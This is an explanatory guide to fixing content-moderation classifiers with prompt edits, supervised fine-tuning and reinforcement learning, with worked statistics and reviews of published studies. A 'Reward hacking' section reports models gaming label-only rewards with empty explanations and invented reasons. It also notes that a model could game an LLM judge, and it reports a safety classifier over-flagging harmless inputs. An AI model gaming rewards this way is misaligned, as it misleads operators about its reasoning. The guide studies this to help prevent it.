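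To address this, Zhou and colleagues sampled extra examples, discarded the uniform groups and drew equally from each label. Training reached its best performance three to five times faster than when they kept the uniform groups. Balancing the labels was crucial for predicting hospital readmission, in a dataset where 22% of patients were readmitted. Without balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, and its macro-F1 (the average F1 across labels) fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. With balancing, it rose to 0.652. On a task about legal contracts, however, training without balancing did slightly better.

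If the news site gave a reward of 4 for catching a violation and 1 for clearing an acceptable comment, standard GRPO with no other rewards would train the model just as if both rewards were 1. All the answers in a group concern the same comment, so the larger reward multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by four, and their ratio, the advantage, stays the same. To make misses count for more, the site would have to include violations more often in training or give their groups more weight in the update.

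### Making the right answer reachable

The site has to make the right answer more likely before using reinforcement learning on the model's confident errors. A better prompt may be enough. If stating the exception for quoted insults in the prompt raised the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.30, the chance that a group of sampled answers contains no correct one would fall from 72% to 0.3%. Training could then make the model apply the exception more reliably.

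A short round of SFT can do the same job. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trained models to detect hateful memes and propaganda. Models trained with SFT and then GRPO did substantially better than models trained with either method alone.

*RAVEN++* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that moderates video ads at Tencent. The system uses SFT for examples where the model misses the violation or gets its main category wrong. It uses reinforcement learning for those where the main category is right but the subcategory, timing or reasoning needs improvement. After release, it adds difficult cases that reviewers identify to the reinforcement learning stage.

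In a one-day test on live traffic, RAVEN++ had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 84.7%, compared with 82.1% and 80.3% for its predecessor. Ji and colleagues changed several parts of the system at once, so dividing the examples may account for only some of this gain.

*BLM-Guard* (2026), another system for moderating ads, does the opposite. It runs the model four times on each example and uses the ones the model always gets wrong for reinforcement learning. This can still work for two reasons. The model may still be able to answer an example it got wrong four times, since a model that is right 20% of the time gets all four tries wrong 41% of the time. BLM-Guard also rewards the format and the quality of the reasoning, so answers with the same wrong label can get different rewards, but those differences improve the reasoning and don't directly teach the model the right label.

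Before training, the site can sample several answers to each corrected example to check whether reinforcement learning is likely to help. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) used this check on an AI agent that operates web pages. On ten tasks where sampled attempts succeeded more often than the model's default attempt, GRPO raised the success rate from 20% to 42% (95% interval for the gain, 8 to 40 points). On tasks the model had already mastered, GRPO didn't improve on SFT at any learning rate.

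### Meta's moderation study

The strongest case for reinforcement learning comes from Liu and colleagues' December 2025 study of content moderation at Meta. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on three tasks from Meta's traffic, each a yes-or-no decision about whether content broke a policy. They compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO.

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. When they first used SFT on thousands of examples, adding GRPO typically raised recall by 5 to 15 percentage points at 90% precision. This gain shrank as the SFT data grew into the tens of thousands of examples. They suggest that heavy SFT ties the model to learned patterns, which leaves it less able to explore other lines of reasoning.

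Much of the improvement on one task came from the model more consistently giving right answers it could already produce. After SFT, a single answer was right 72% of the time, and adding GRPO raised this to 82%. With 32 sampled answers per item, at least half were right on 77% of items before GRPO and 83% after it.

The abstract claims that reinforcement learning needs up to 100 times less data than SFT. This figure rests on one task and a further experiment with a different model, Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues sampled six answers to each training example and sorted the examples into three groups: easy ones, where all six answers were right; hard ones, where all six were wrong; and disagreements, where the answers differed. They then ran GRPO on different subsets:

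| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreements and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreements only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreements worked as well as training on the whole set, as the theory of mixed groups would predict. The figure of 100 appears to combine a factor of about ten from using reinforcement learning instead of SFT with a factor of about eleven from cutting 677 examples to 61.

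The published counts of 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy examples add up to 703, not 677. Removing the 76 hard examples from 677 does leave 601, so the error is probably in one of the other two counts. If the 61 is right, there were 540 easy examples. If the 566 is right, there were only 35 disagreements. Either way, the disagreements were a small part of the data.

In the table, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86 when Liu and colleagues removed only the hard examples, which doesn't support their claim that removing these examples consistently improved performance. The large improvement came when they removed the easy examples as well. Hard examples are still worth checking, since a model may always get an example "wrong" because its label is wrong.

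The comparison with SFT may also be unfair. Liu and colleagues chose high-quality examples for reinforcement learning and drew them in the same way as their ground-truth data. They don't say that the tens of thousands of SFT examples met the same standard, and expert labelling at Meta is slow enough to make that unlikely. In Google's clickbait experiment, which used no reinforcement learning, a few hundred expert labels worked better than a much larger number of crowd labels. A fairer test would have given both methods the same few hundred examples.

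The selection method is useful even if the factor of 100 is too high. It finds disagreements by comparing several answers to the same input, so it doesn't need labels. The news site could sample several answers to each of thousands of unlabelled comments and send reviewers only the comments on which the classifier's answers conflict. It would still need its audits to find confident errors, which this method misses.

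Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels but more computing. On one task, recall at 90% precision was only 18% when each update used 128 samples, but 81% with 1,024 and 85% with 2,048. The model's score on that task also depended on the number of answers per input. It was below 0.2 with 8 or 16 answers and 0.65 with 64. On another task, the score rose only from 0.53 to 0.62. A site that gets poor results with few answers per input may not have tested reinforcement learning fairly.

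### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the operator didn't intend. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the final label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Its answers became a few empty phrases followed by "True" or "False", and performance soon stopped improving.

The shorter explanations also made one of their measurements misleading. The model appeared to make fewer factual errors, but largely because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that can be wrong. The news site should therefore count errors per statement as well as per explanation.

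A reward that favours answers with no working shown can do more damage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on a single maths example for which such an answer earned a high reward. Within 58 steps, average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on a standard set of maths problems fell from 65% to 48%. Responses shortened before accuracy dropped, so an operator can use their average length as an early warning.

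At Meta, starting with SFT prevented some but not all of these problems. Models trained with GRPO alone increasingly ignored their instructions. Those that began with SFT kept the required structure, but they more often gave plausible explanations that the policy or the content didn't support. Rewarding only the label doesn't discourage this, because an invented reason gets the same reward as a sound one if the label is right.

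Liu and colleagues therefore added three rewards to the one for the correct label. One was for using the required format and another for keeping the reasoning within a target length. The third came from a rubric that assessed whether the reasoning followed the instructions and applied the policy correctly. The four rewards had equal weight. F1 on one task changed as follows:

| Rewards | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
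|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The rubric helped both models, but the length reward helped only one. The intervals around these scores extend about 10 points on each side, so the exact gains are uncertain. Qwen3 8B scored 0.87 on the same task in the experiment with disagreements, so the two experiments presumably used different test conditions, and their scores shouldn't be compared.

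Liu and colleagues reduced the other problem, polarised scores, with the prompt change and the averaging described earlier. On one task, the benefit of averaging levelled off at about four lines of reasoning. Averaging also takes more computation, because the classifier has to reason several times about each comment.

A language model that judges the reasoning can also be reward-hacked, since the classifier may learn to write what the judge scores highly. Where possible, the site should reward something a program can check. *Xuanwu* gives part of its reward for reproducing the text that broke the rules, and subtracts for missed or invented characters. The news site's reviewers already record the clause that applied and the words that triggered it, so a program could check whether the classifier cites the same clause and whether its quotation appears in the comment.

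Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on disease labels made several models worse at explaining their reading of radiology reports. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then restored some of that ability. For two of the models, explanations became more complete in most of the groups of reports tested.

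### Contrary and later results

Other classification studies have been less favourable to reinforcement learning. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, gave SFT and GRPO the same training data, between 1,225 and 16,000 examples per task. They also tested a combined method in which the model guesses a label, reasons about it and then gives a final answer. SFT trains the guess, and a reward for the final label and the format trains the rest. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 4B:

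| Task (number of labels) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (5) | 45.9% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| Assistant requests (18) | 69.0% | 92.6% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| Emotions in tweets (6) | 51.2% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| News topics (5) | 80.4% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |

SFT beat GRPO on every task, and did so again with a second Qwen model. The combined method did best, but with Qwen3 its lead over SFT was always less than one point.

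The tasks may partly explain why the results differ from those in Meta's study. Choosing a topic or an emotion requires little reasoning about written rules and often depends on conventions that the model can learn directly from labels. The settings may also have hurt GRPO. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per input, and the same number gave very poor results on one of Meta's tasks.

Zhou and colleagues used tasks with long documents, where reasoning should help more, and 7,000 to 8,500 training examples per task. Their full system, which ends with reinforcement learning, beat SFT on labels alone by 2.2 points of macro-F1 on hospital readmissions and 0.4 on contracts, and tied with it on research papers. It had a clearer advantage in the quality of its explanations. These gains may not justify the extra work for a site that needs only labels.

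Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked how much reinforcement learning adds after SFT. Their benchmark contains 1,877 synthetic problems in which a model must diagnose why another model's training failed. After SFT on 1,200 worked examples, the model scored 0.785 on the harder problems. Fifteen steps of GRPO on the untrained model raised its score only from 0.311 to 0.314, although so short a run is a weak test.

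After SFT, they ran 60 steps of GRPO. The score rose by 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar kinds of problem, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so there were few differences within each group for GRPO to learn from.

SFT can also train the model on its own correct answers, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this method with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using the same inputs and checker. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on inputs selected for training. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning for three rounds closed only about 30% of the gap. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which may account for some of its advantage. The result covers only one artificial task and one model.

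*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found, by contrast, that SFT could generalise better than reinforcement learning to new kinds of problem when it had carefully mixed training data and used as many sampled answers. The choice of data can therefore reverse a comparison between the two methods.

The choice of data matters just as much in reinforcement learning. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a safety classifier that flagged too many harmless inputs after heavy SFT. The researchers added GRPO to correct this. When the harmless examples for GRPO resembled those used in SFT, the model earned an almost perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless test inputs. The researchers therefore used separate datasets for the two stages. For reinforcement learning, the news site could similarly reserve some acceptable comments on topics that SFT didn't cover.

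None of these studies repeats Meta's comparison on moderation data. Meta's finding that a few hundred examples can be enough is plausible for tasks where the model must reason through a written policy and sometimes gets the answer right. The claim of a hundredfold saving is still based on 61 examples from one task.

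## Choosing between prompts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An operator with corrected labels can use them to improve the prompt or to train a model. The most direct comparison of the two is the November 2026 study by Šuppa and Kopčan, who replaced the classifiers from 24 research papers with Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, and kept each paper's test data and scoring.

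### A prompt with no labels

Šuppa and Kopčan counted Jev as a replacement for a published method if it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower. With only a prompt, Jev met this standard on 12 of the 46 test sets. It replaced all 8 methods that had not learned from their paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had, and two of those four had used only a few examples. The number of possible labels also mattered. Jev succeeded on five of the six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300.

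On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score, at a median cost of $0.05 per 1,000 items. It beat the published score on 8 test sets and fell short on 30, and on 8 more the difference could have been due to chance. A site that already has a classifier trained on its own labels therefore shouldn't expect a plain prompt to match it. A site without labels can test a prompt cheaply, and it needs to, because the researchers couldn't tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough.

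### The same 500 labels

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several methods 500 training labels on 13 tasks where the prompt had fallen short. They measured each method by how much of the shortfall it removed:

share of the gap closed = (method's score − prompt-only score) / (published score − prompt-only score)

On LifeTox, a dataset of unsafe advice, the prompt alone scored 78.4, the improved prompts 93.1 and the published method 96.5. The improved prompts therefore closed 81% of the gap between the prompt alone and the published method, (93.1 − 78.4) / (96.5 − 78.4). On a set of scientific abstracts, the gap was so small that closing 72% of it added less than 3 points.

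| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published method | Median cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the prompt's scores | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Calibration and optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| LoRA on a 27-billion-parameter model | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

An encoder is a small model of the kind Roblox fine-tuned, such as RoBERTa. A GPU-hour is one hour on a graphics processor. The methods also used 376 to 1,000 validation labels to choose settings, so the total for "500 labels" is 876 to 1,500.

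The optimised questions were more than a better prompt. A language model wrote many versions of the question, some of which split it into several narrower ones. Jev answered them on 400 training examples, and the researchers fitted a small logistic regression that turned its answers into a label. With two labels, such a regression has the form:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …))

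Here a₁ might be Jev's probability that a comment names a group, and a₂ its probability that the writer calls the group's members inferior. Training sets the constant b and the weights w. Then, in each of four rounds, the language model received the four best questions and the eight worst mistakes and wrote 20 new versions. On 6 of the 13 tasks, the questions chosen in one run also included eight similar labelled examples for each input.

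Calibration and labelled examples seem to matter more than the prompt's wording. On eight of the tasks, ordinary GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on their errors, closed 35 to 40% of the gap. GEPA with calibration and labelled examples closed 66%, which was not clearly different from the 72% closed by the paper's own method.

LoRA fine-tuning was more accurate than optimising the questions, by an average of 3.7 points (95% interval 2.6 to 5.1). The LoRA version used a different model, Qwen3.8-27B. When that model answered the optimised questions without fine-tuning, it scored lower than the LoRA version on all 13 tasks, and clearly lower on eight, so the change of model alone is unlikely to explain the lead. The researchers had optimised those questions for Jev, however, and Qwen might have done somewhat better with questions optimised for it.

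Four of the tasks resemble the news site's. The scores are macro-F1:

| Test set | Prompt only | Optimised questions | Encoder | LoRA | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeTox (unsafe advice) | 78.4 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| HateXplain | 55.6 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Implicit Hate | 41.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Latent Hate | 58.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 |

The researchers had to reconstruct the three hate speech test sets, so the published scores on those sets are only a rough guide. The other columns all use the same items. LoRA came first on all four tasks, although it had only one training run on each.

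Building either kind of classifier is cheap compared with labelling, but running costs differ more. At $0.05 per 1,000 comments, Jev would cost the news site $5 for 100,000 comments. The financial compliance classifier described earlier runs on a processor that costs $134 a day, however little it is used. At those prices, a site's own processor would be cheaper only above about 2.7 million comments a day, and only if one processor could handle them all.

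### Models that read a long policy

Jev answers short questions, but a moderation policy can run to several pages. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason through whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's technical report on the two sizes of the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives results from an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right for every policy.

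| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training on policies | 32.5% |

These figures understate how accurately a model applies each policy. If its errors were independent, a model that applied each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right on only 48% of items.

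The larger safeguard model's 3-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is weak evidence that the safeguard model was better. gpt-5-thinking scored higher on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot requests, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.3%, and OpenAI has since released much stronger general models. The safeguard model's 14-point gain over gpt-oss-120b is more informative, because it shows that training can make a model better at using the policy in its prompt. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, which scored highest, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching experts' judgements. Safety Reasoner may also be larger, so the training may not explain its whole lead.

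OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, and that the model's reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when policies change quickly, examples are scarce or the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, and when speed matters less than good labels. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies written as prompts for the model.

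### People building their own filters

Prompts also have an advantage when the person making the classifier has little time. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each person first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove" as a test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One learned from labelled examples, one used keyword rules and one used prompts.

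Prompts gave the filters with the highest F1 score, 0.14 above labelling and 0.11 above rules. The gain came from recall, which was 0.21 higher than with labelling, but accuracy was almost identical. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments, so prompts caught about seven more unwanted comments than labelling did. For accuracy to stay the same, they must also have removed about seven more comments that people wanted to keep.

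The prompts improved quickly and then stalled. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. Some added a misclassified comment to the prompt as an example, but the model still got it wrong. Participants looked at an average of 53 comments when writing prompts and 133 when labelling, which matters if the comments are unpleasant to read. Even so, no method was a clear overall favourite. Participants who couldn't put their preferences into words found labelling easiest.

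The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its prompts ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and its labels trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, instead of fine-tuning a language model. It therefore doesn't show how prompting compares with SFT. The early plateau is still a useful warning that repeatedly rewording the same rule may stop improving the results.

### Why published label counts differ so much

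Estimates of how many labels a good classifier needs include 61, 500 and tens of thousands, but much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different things.

The number of labels a trained classifier needs depends partly on what it has to beat. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measured how many labels small fine-tuned models needed to overtake larger general ones. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the small models needed 350 labels to beat a general model with a plain prompt, 9,000 to beat one with labelled examples in its prompt, and 20,000 to beat models that had also been tuned on the task. OpenAI's "tens of thousands" is likewise the number of labels it can take to beat a strong reasoning model that reads the policy.

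The task matters as much. The break-even point against a plain prompt ranged from 30 labelled examples for sorting questions by type to 4,250 for answering yes-or-no questions. Tasks with two possible labels generally needed more training data than tasks with several. This fits Šuppa and Kopčan's finding that prompts alone do well on two-label tasks, since training adds less when the prompt already works well. Pecher and colleagues used general models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini, so the break-even points today are probably higher.

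The number of labels needed also depends on the base model. With the same 500 labels, the encoder closed 59% of the gap and the 27-billion-parameter model closed 97%. Google's experiment with expert labels suggests that label quality can matter even more.

Researchers also measure success differently. Meta's prompt change greatly raised recall at a fixed precision without any new labels. A study that used this measure could credit extra labels with an improvement that came from better-spread scores. Luck in training also affects how many labels fine-tuning needs. On the positive-or-negative task, Pecher and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model needed 350 labels to break even with a plain prompt, but 900 when they required it to win even after an unlucky training run.

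The news site can measure its own learning curve by training on 100, 200 and 400 of its labels and scoring each version on the same test comments. If the score is still rising at 400, more labels are likely to help.

### The methods side by side

The figures below are rough, and they leave out the time needed to settle labels and test the result.

| Method | Data needed | Time to take effect | Running cost | Access required | How to reverse it | Typical side effect |
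|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a rule in the prompt | A few diagnosed errors | Minutes | Slightly longer prompt | Prompt | Restore the old text | Changes decisions on unrelated comments |
| Automatic prompt search | 100–500 labels, plus validation data | Minutes to hours | Longer prompt, sometimes several questions | Prompt | Restore the old text | Fits the validation examples too closely |
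| New threshold | A weighted audit with enough violations | Minutes | None | Scores | Restore the old number | Reduces one kind of error and increases the other |
| Library of past cases | Hundreds to tens of thousands of cases | Minutes to hours | A search for every input | Prompt or decision step | Delete or relabel the case | Spreads a wrong label to similar comments |
| SFT with LoRA | A few hundred labels or more | Hours to weeks | Hosting the model | Weights or a tuning service | Remove the adapter | Over-correction and forgetting |
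| Reinforcement learning | Often a few hundred expert labels, including some that the model gets right only sometimes | Days to weeks | High, because the model reasons before answering | Weights or a tuning service | Restore the old weights | Extreme scores and empty explanations |

A method that is easy to reverse suits a correction the site is unsure about. Training suits a distinction the site expects to keep for years, because the labels will stay valid.

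### Case 1: one new exception to a rule

Suppose the news site bans phone numbers in comments and then decides to allow the public office numbers of elected politicians. It should start by editing the prompt to state the exception and include two similar examples, one with a politician's office number and one with the same politician's home number.

Training would be a poor first choice because the site has no errors to learn from yet. A model trained on the site's old labels would also learn the wrong rule, since reviewers marked every comment containing an office number as a violation. The site has to relabel those comments before using them for anything.

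The model may lack information about which numbers are public. If reviewers can't tell from the comment either, a clearer rule won't help. The site could instead keep a list of official numbers and have a program mark any matches in the model's input. The model can then still classify the rest of the comment, because a rule that approved every comment with a listed number would also let through threats.

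If the site's classifier never sees the policy, the site can't correct the classifier through a prompt. It could send only comments with phone numbers to a model that reads the policy. If the site has a fine-tuned model that sees the policy but ignores the new exception, it should retrain the model on several versions of the rule, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did, so that it can make the next change just by editing the policy.

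### Case 2: 500 reviewed errors around a subtle boundary

Suppose the site allows harsh criticism of a religion but not contempt for its followers. The classifier often confuses the two, and reviewers have decided the correct labels for 500 comments it got wrong. This is the strongest case for SFT, because people can label such comments more reliably than they can explain the difference.

To prevent over-correction, the site has to combine the 500 errors with decisions confirmed as correct from both sides of the same boundary. It also has to reserve some errors for validation and testing. It might use 300 errors for training and 100 for each of the other two sets, then add 600 correct decisions to the training set and a suitable number to the others.

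Before training, the editor should spend an hour stating the distinction in the prompt. If the errors come from a convention that the prompt omits, as on some of the datasets where ERGO did well, this may fix many of them. The site can then fine-tune with LoRA on the revised prompt and compare the model with and without fine-tuning on the same held-out comments. In Šuppa and Kopčan's study, LoRA led by an average of 3.7 points across mixed measures. The same lead in accuracy would mean about 18 fewer mistakes on 500 test comments, and the editor can judge whether that is worth the work of maintaining a model.

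A site that can't fine-tune its model can still use the labels. It can ask the model narrower questions, such as whether a comment describes believers or only their beliefs, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the answers. The provider only needs to return the model's probabilities for those answers.

Reinforcement learning would help little here if the site needs only the label, because it learns slowly from confident errors. If the boundary moved every few weeks, a case library such as CaseLaw's might be easier to keep up to date than a trained model.

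### Case 3: a reasoning-heavy policy with 200 expert labels

Suppose the site bans false claims about how to vote. A reviewer has to identify the claim, work out which election it concerns, check it against the official rules supplied with the comment, and consider exceptions for satire and quotations. Experts have labelled 200 comments.

The site should first give a strong reasoning model the policy as a series of steps. It should use half the labels to improve the prompt and keep the other half for testing, which would measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 8 points.

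It should then have the model answer each of the first 100 comments five times. If the answers vary, taking the majority may fix some errors without training. If the answers were independent, for example, a majority of five would raise the chance of a correct result from 70% to 84% on a comment the model usually gets right, but lower it from 30% to 16% on one it usually gets wrong. Liu and colleagues' figures for one task at Meta suggest that a vote over 32 answers would have achieved about half the gain from reinforcement learning, at 32 times the running cost.

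Reinforcement learning becomes attractive when voting helps but costs too much to run on every comment, because training can make the better answers more frequent. Meta's study supports trying it with only 200 labels, the number of training examples in one of its three tasks. But the model can learn from the label reward only on examples that produce mixed answers. These were about 9% of the examples in Meta's filtering experiment and 22% in Zhou and colleagues' work on research papers. At those rates, 200 labels would include only 18 to 44 useful examples.

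The site would benefit from expert labels on more comments where the model gives conflicting answers. It also needs more test comments, because training on all 200 would leave none. At Meta's pace of a few hundred expert labels a week, labelling both sets would take another week or two, plus the time for corrections.

If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling more answers won't help. The site should check the label and the policy, then see whether a better prompt or a stronger model ever produces the right answer. It could also use SFT on the labels alone, but 200 labels without written reasons would teach the model little about how to work through the steps.

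### When to combine methods

Optimising the prompt and then training the model can work better than doing either alone. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) optimised prompts with MIPROv2 and then trained the model with GRPO. On average, the combination scored 5 points higher than optimised prompts alone and 3 points higher than GRPO alone. The experiments covered two 8-billion-parameter models and three tasks, only one of which was classification, so the gain for a classifier may differ.

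It makes sense to improve the prompt before starting reinforcement learning, because the model then produces more correct answers to reward. This order also avoids training the model on a prompt that the site is about to change.

Zhou and colleagues used a prompt in another way. They had a language model learn a rulebook from errors, and a strong model used the rulebook to write reasons for the training examples. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the reasons and finished with reinforcement learning. The table shows macro-F1 at each stage, along with ordinary SFT on labels alone:

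| Method | Contracts | Research papers | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, plain prompt | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Strong model with rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Small model, SFT on labels | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Small model, SFT on reasons and labels | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Small model, reasons then reinforcement learning | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rulebook was useful even after training. Without it, the final score fell from 0.652 to 0.607 on hospital readmission, but by less than 0.01 on the other two tasks. The small model benefited from the rules mainly through training. Putting a rulebook directly in its prompt lowered its scores on contracts and research papers and raised them only on readmission.

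This combination makes rules harder to change, which the scores don't measure. The finished model no longer has the rulebook in its prompt, so changing a rule means generating new reasons and training again. The news site could train the model on its permanent distinctions and keep the policy in the prompt for rules that change, provided the training data includes several versions of the policy.

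Operators can also combine models. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. If a small model at the news site passed on 10% of comments, the expensive model would process 10,000 instead of 100,000. The first model needs a low threshold, because the second never receives the violations it misses. If the first caught 95% of violations and the second caught 90% of those it received, together they would catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Improving only the second model could never raise that figure above 95%, so the site should find out which model made each error before correcting either.

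## Testing a correction and keeping it working

Whichever method the news site chooses, it has to check that the new version fixes the reported errors without making new ones elsewhere. It also has to keep checking after release, because the traffic, the policy and the underlying model all change.

### Four test sets

No single score can show whether a correction worked, so the site needs four sets of comments.

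| Test set | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected examples behind the fix | The fix took effect | Whether the classifier only memorised them |
| Unseen cases of the same kind | The fix generalises | Whether it harmed other decisions |
| Cases the old version got right | The fix caused few regressions among them | How common new errors are in real traffic |
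| A fresh audit sample | The overall effect on real traffic | Rare errors |

If the new version still flags the quoted insults that the site used to write the fix, the fix failed. Clearing them is only weak evidence that the fix works, because a case library returns stored labels and a fine-tuned model may have memorised the text. Unseen cases from the test part of the site's three-way split are more informative. They should include sincere uses of the insult as well as quotations, because otherwise a version that accepts every comment containing the word would pass.

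The regression set should also cover the site's other rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite of core cases and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model, prompt or retrieval method changes.

The site should run both versions on every set, even where it already has the old version's answers, because language models can give different answers to the same input. If the old version gets a comment right half the time, the comment may be among the corrected examples only because that version happened to get it wrong once. Rerunning the unchanged old version on 100 such comments would appear to fix about 50 of them. Similarly, some cases that the old version got right once will look like regressions when rerun.

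### Comparing two versions on the same items

Suppose the site runs both versions on 1,000 audited comments. The new version fixes 30 of the old version's errors and makes 12 new ones. On the other 958 comments, both are right or both are wrong. McNemar's test, which You and colleagues recommend for comparing prompts, uses only the comments whose result changed:

χ² = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

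If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 42 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, like a coin toss. The gap between fixes and new errors would then have a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5. The actual gap of 18 is 2.8 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives 7.7. By chance, the squared ratio would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 7.7 less than 1% of the time. When only a few results change, the site should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

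Using the same comments for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If accuracy rose from 90% to 91.8% on two separate samples of 1,000 comments, the gain would have a typical error of 1.3 points and could easily be luck. If both versions were tested on the same 1,000 comments, the typical error would be about 0.65 points.

The correction fixed 30 errors but introduced 12 new ones in 1,000 comments, a net gain of 18. If the comments are a random sample, that means about 1,200 new errors in every 100,000 comments. McNemar's test also counts all errors equally, though some may do more harm than others. If the 30 fixes clear acceptable comments, the 12 new errors let abuse through, and a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the correction prevents 30 wrongful flags but adds harm equivalent to 48. An editor should therefore read all 12 new errors. If most involve the same rule,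 the fix is probably too broad.

A regression test with no failures can also be misleading. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the new version's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen comments is 5% when pn is about 3, so a test with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of about 3/n. If the new version correctly passes 300 acceptable comments that the old version also passed, it could still wrongly flag 1% of such comments. The site currently passes 97,020 acceptable comments, so a 1% failure rate would add about 970 wrongful flags and almost double the present 980. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the site would need to test about 3,000 such comments without a failure.

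### Weighing fixes against new errors

Imagine a fix that catches 100 more violations but raises the share of acceptable comments that the site wrongly flags from 1.0% to 1.3%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| Violations missed | 400 | 300 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 980 | 1,274 |
| Precision | 62% | 57% |
| Recall | 80% | 85% |

The fix adds 394 flags, of which 294 are wrongful and only 100, about a quarter, are right. Total errors rise from 1,380 to 1,574, so the site is worse off if both kinds of error are equally bad. It is better off only if a miss is more than 2.94 times as bad as a wrongful flag. An editor might accept 294 more wrongful flags to catch 100 threats of violence, but not to catch 100 rude remarks.

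A random audit of 1,000 comments would probably miss this change, since it would include only about one extra catch and three extra wrongful flags. Reviewers can work more efficiently by running both versions on all 100,000 comments and labelling only those on which they disagree, because the update makes no difference to the rest. If the new version only adds flags, there are 394 comments to label, and labelling a random 200 of them would give the share of added flags that are wrong to within about 4 percentage points.

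### Regressions when overall accuracy rises

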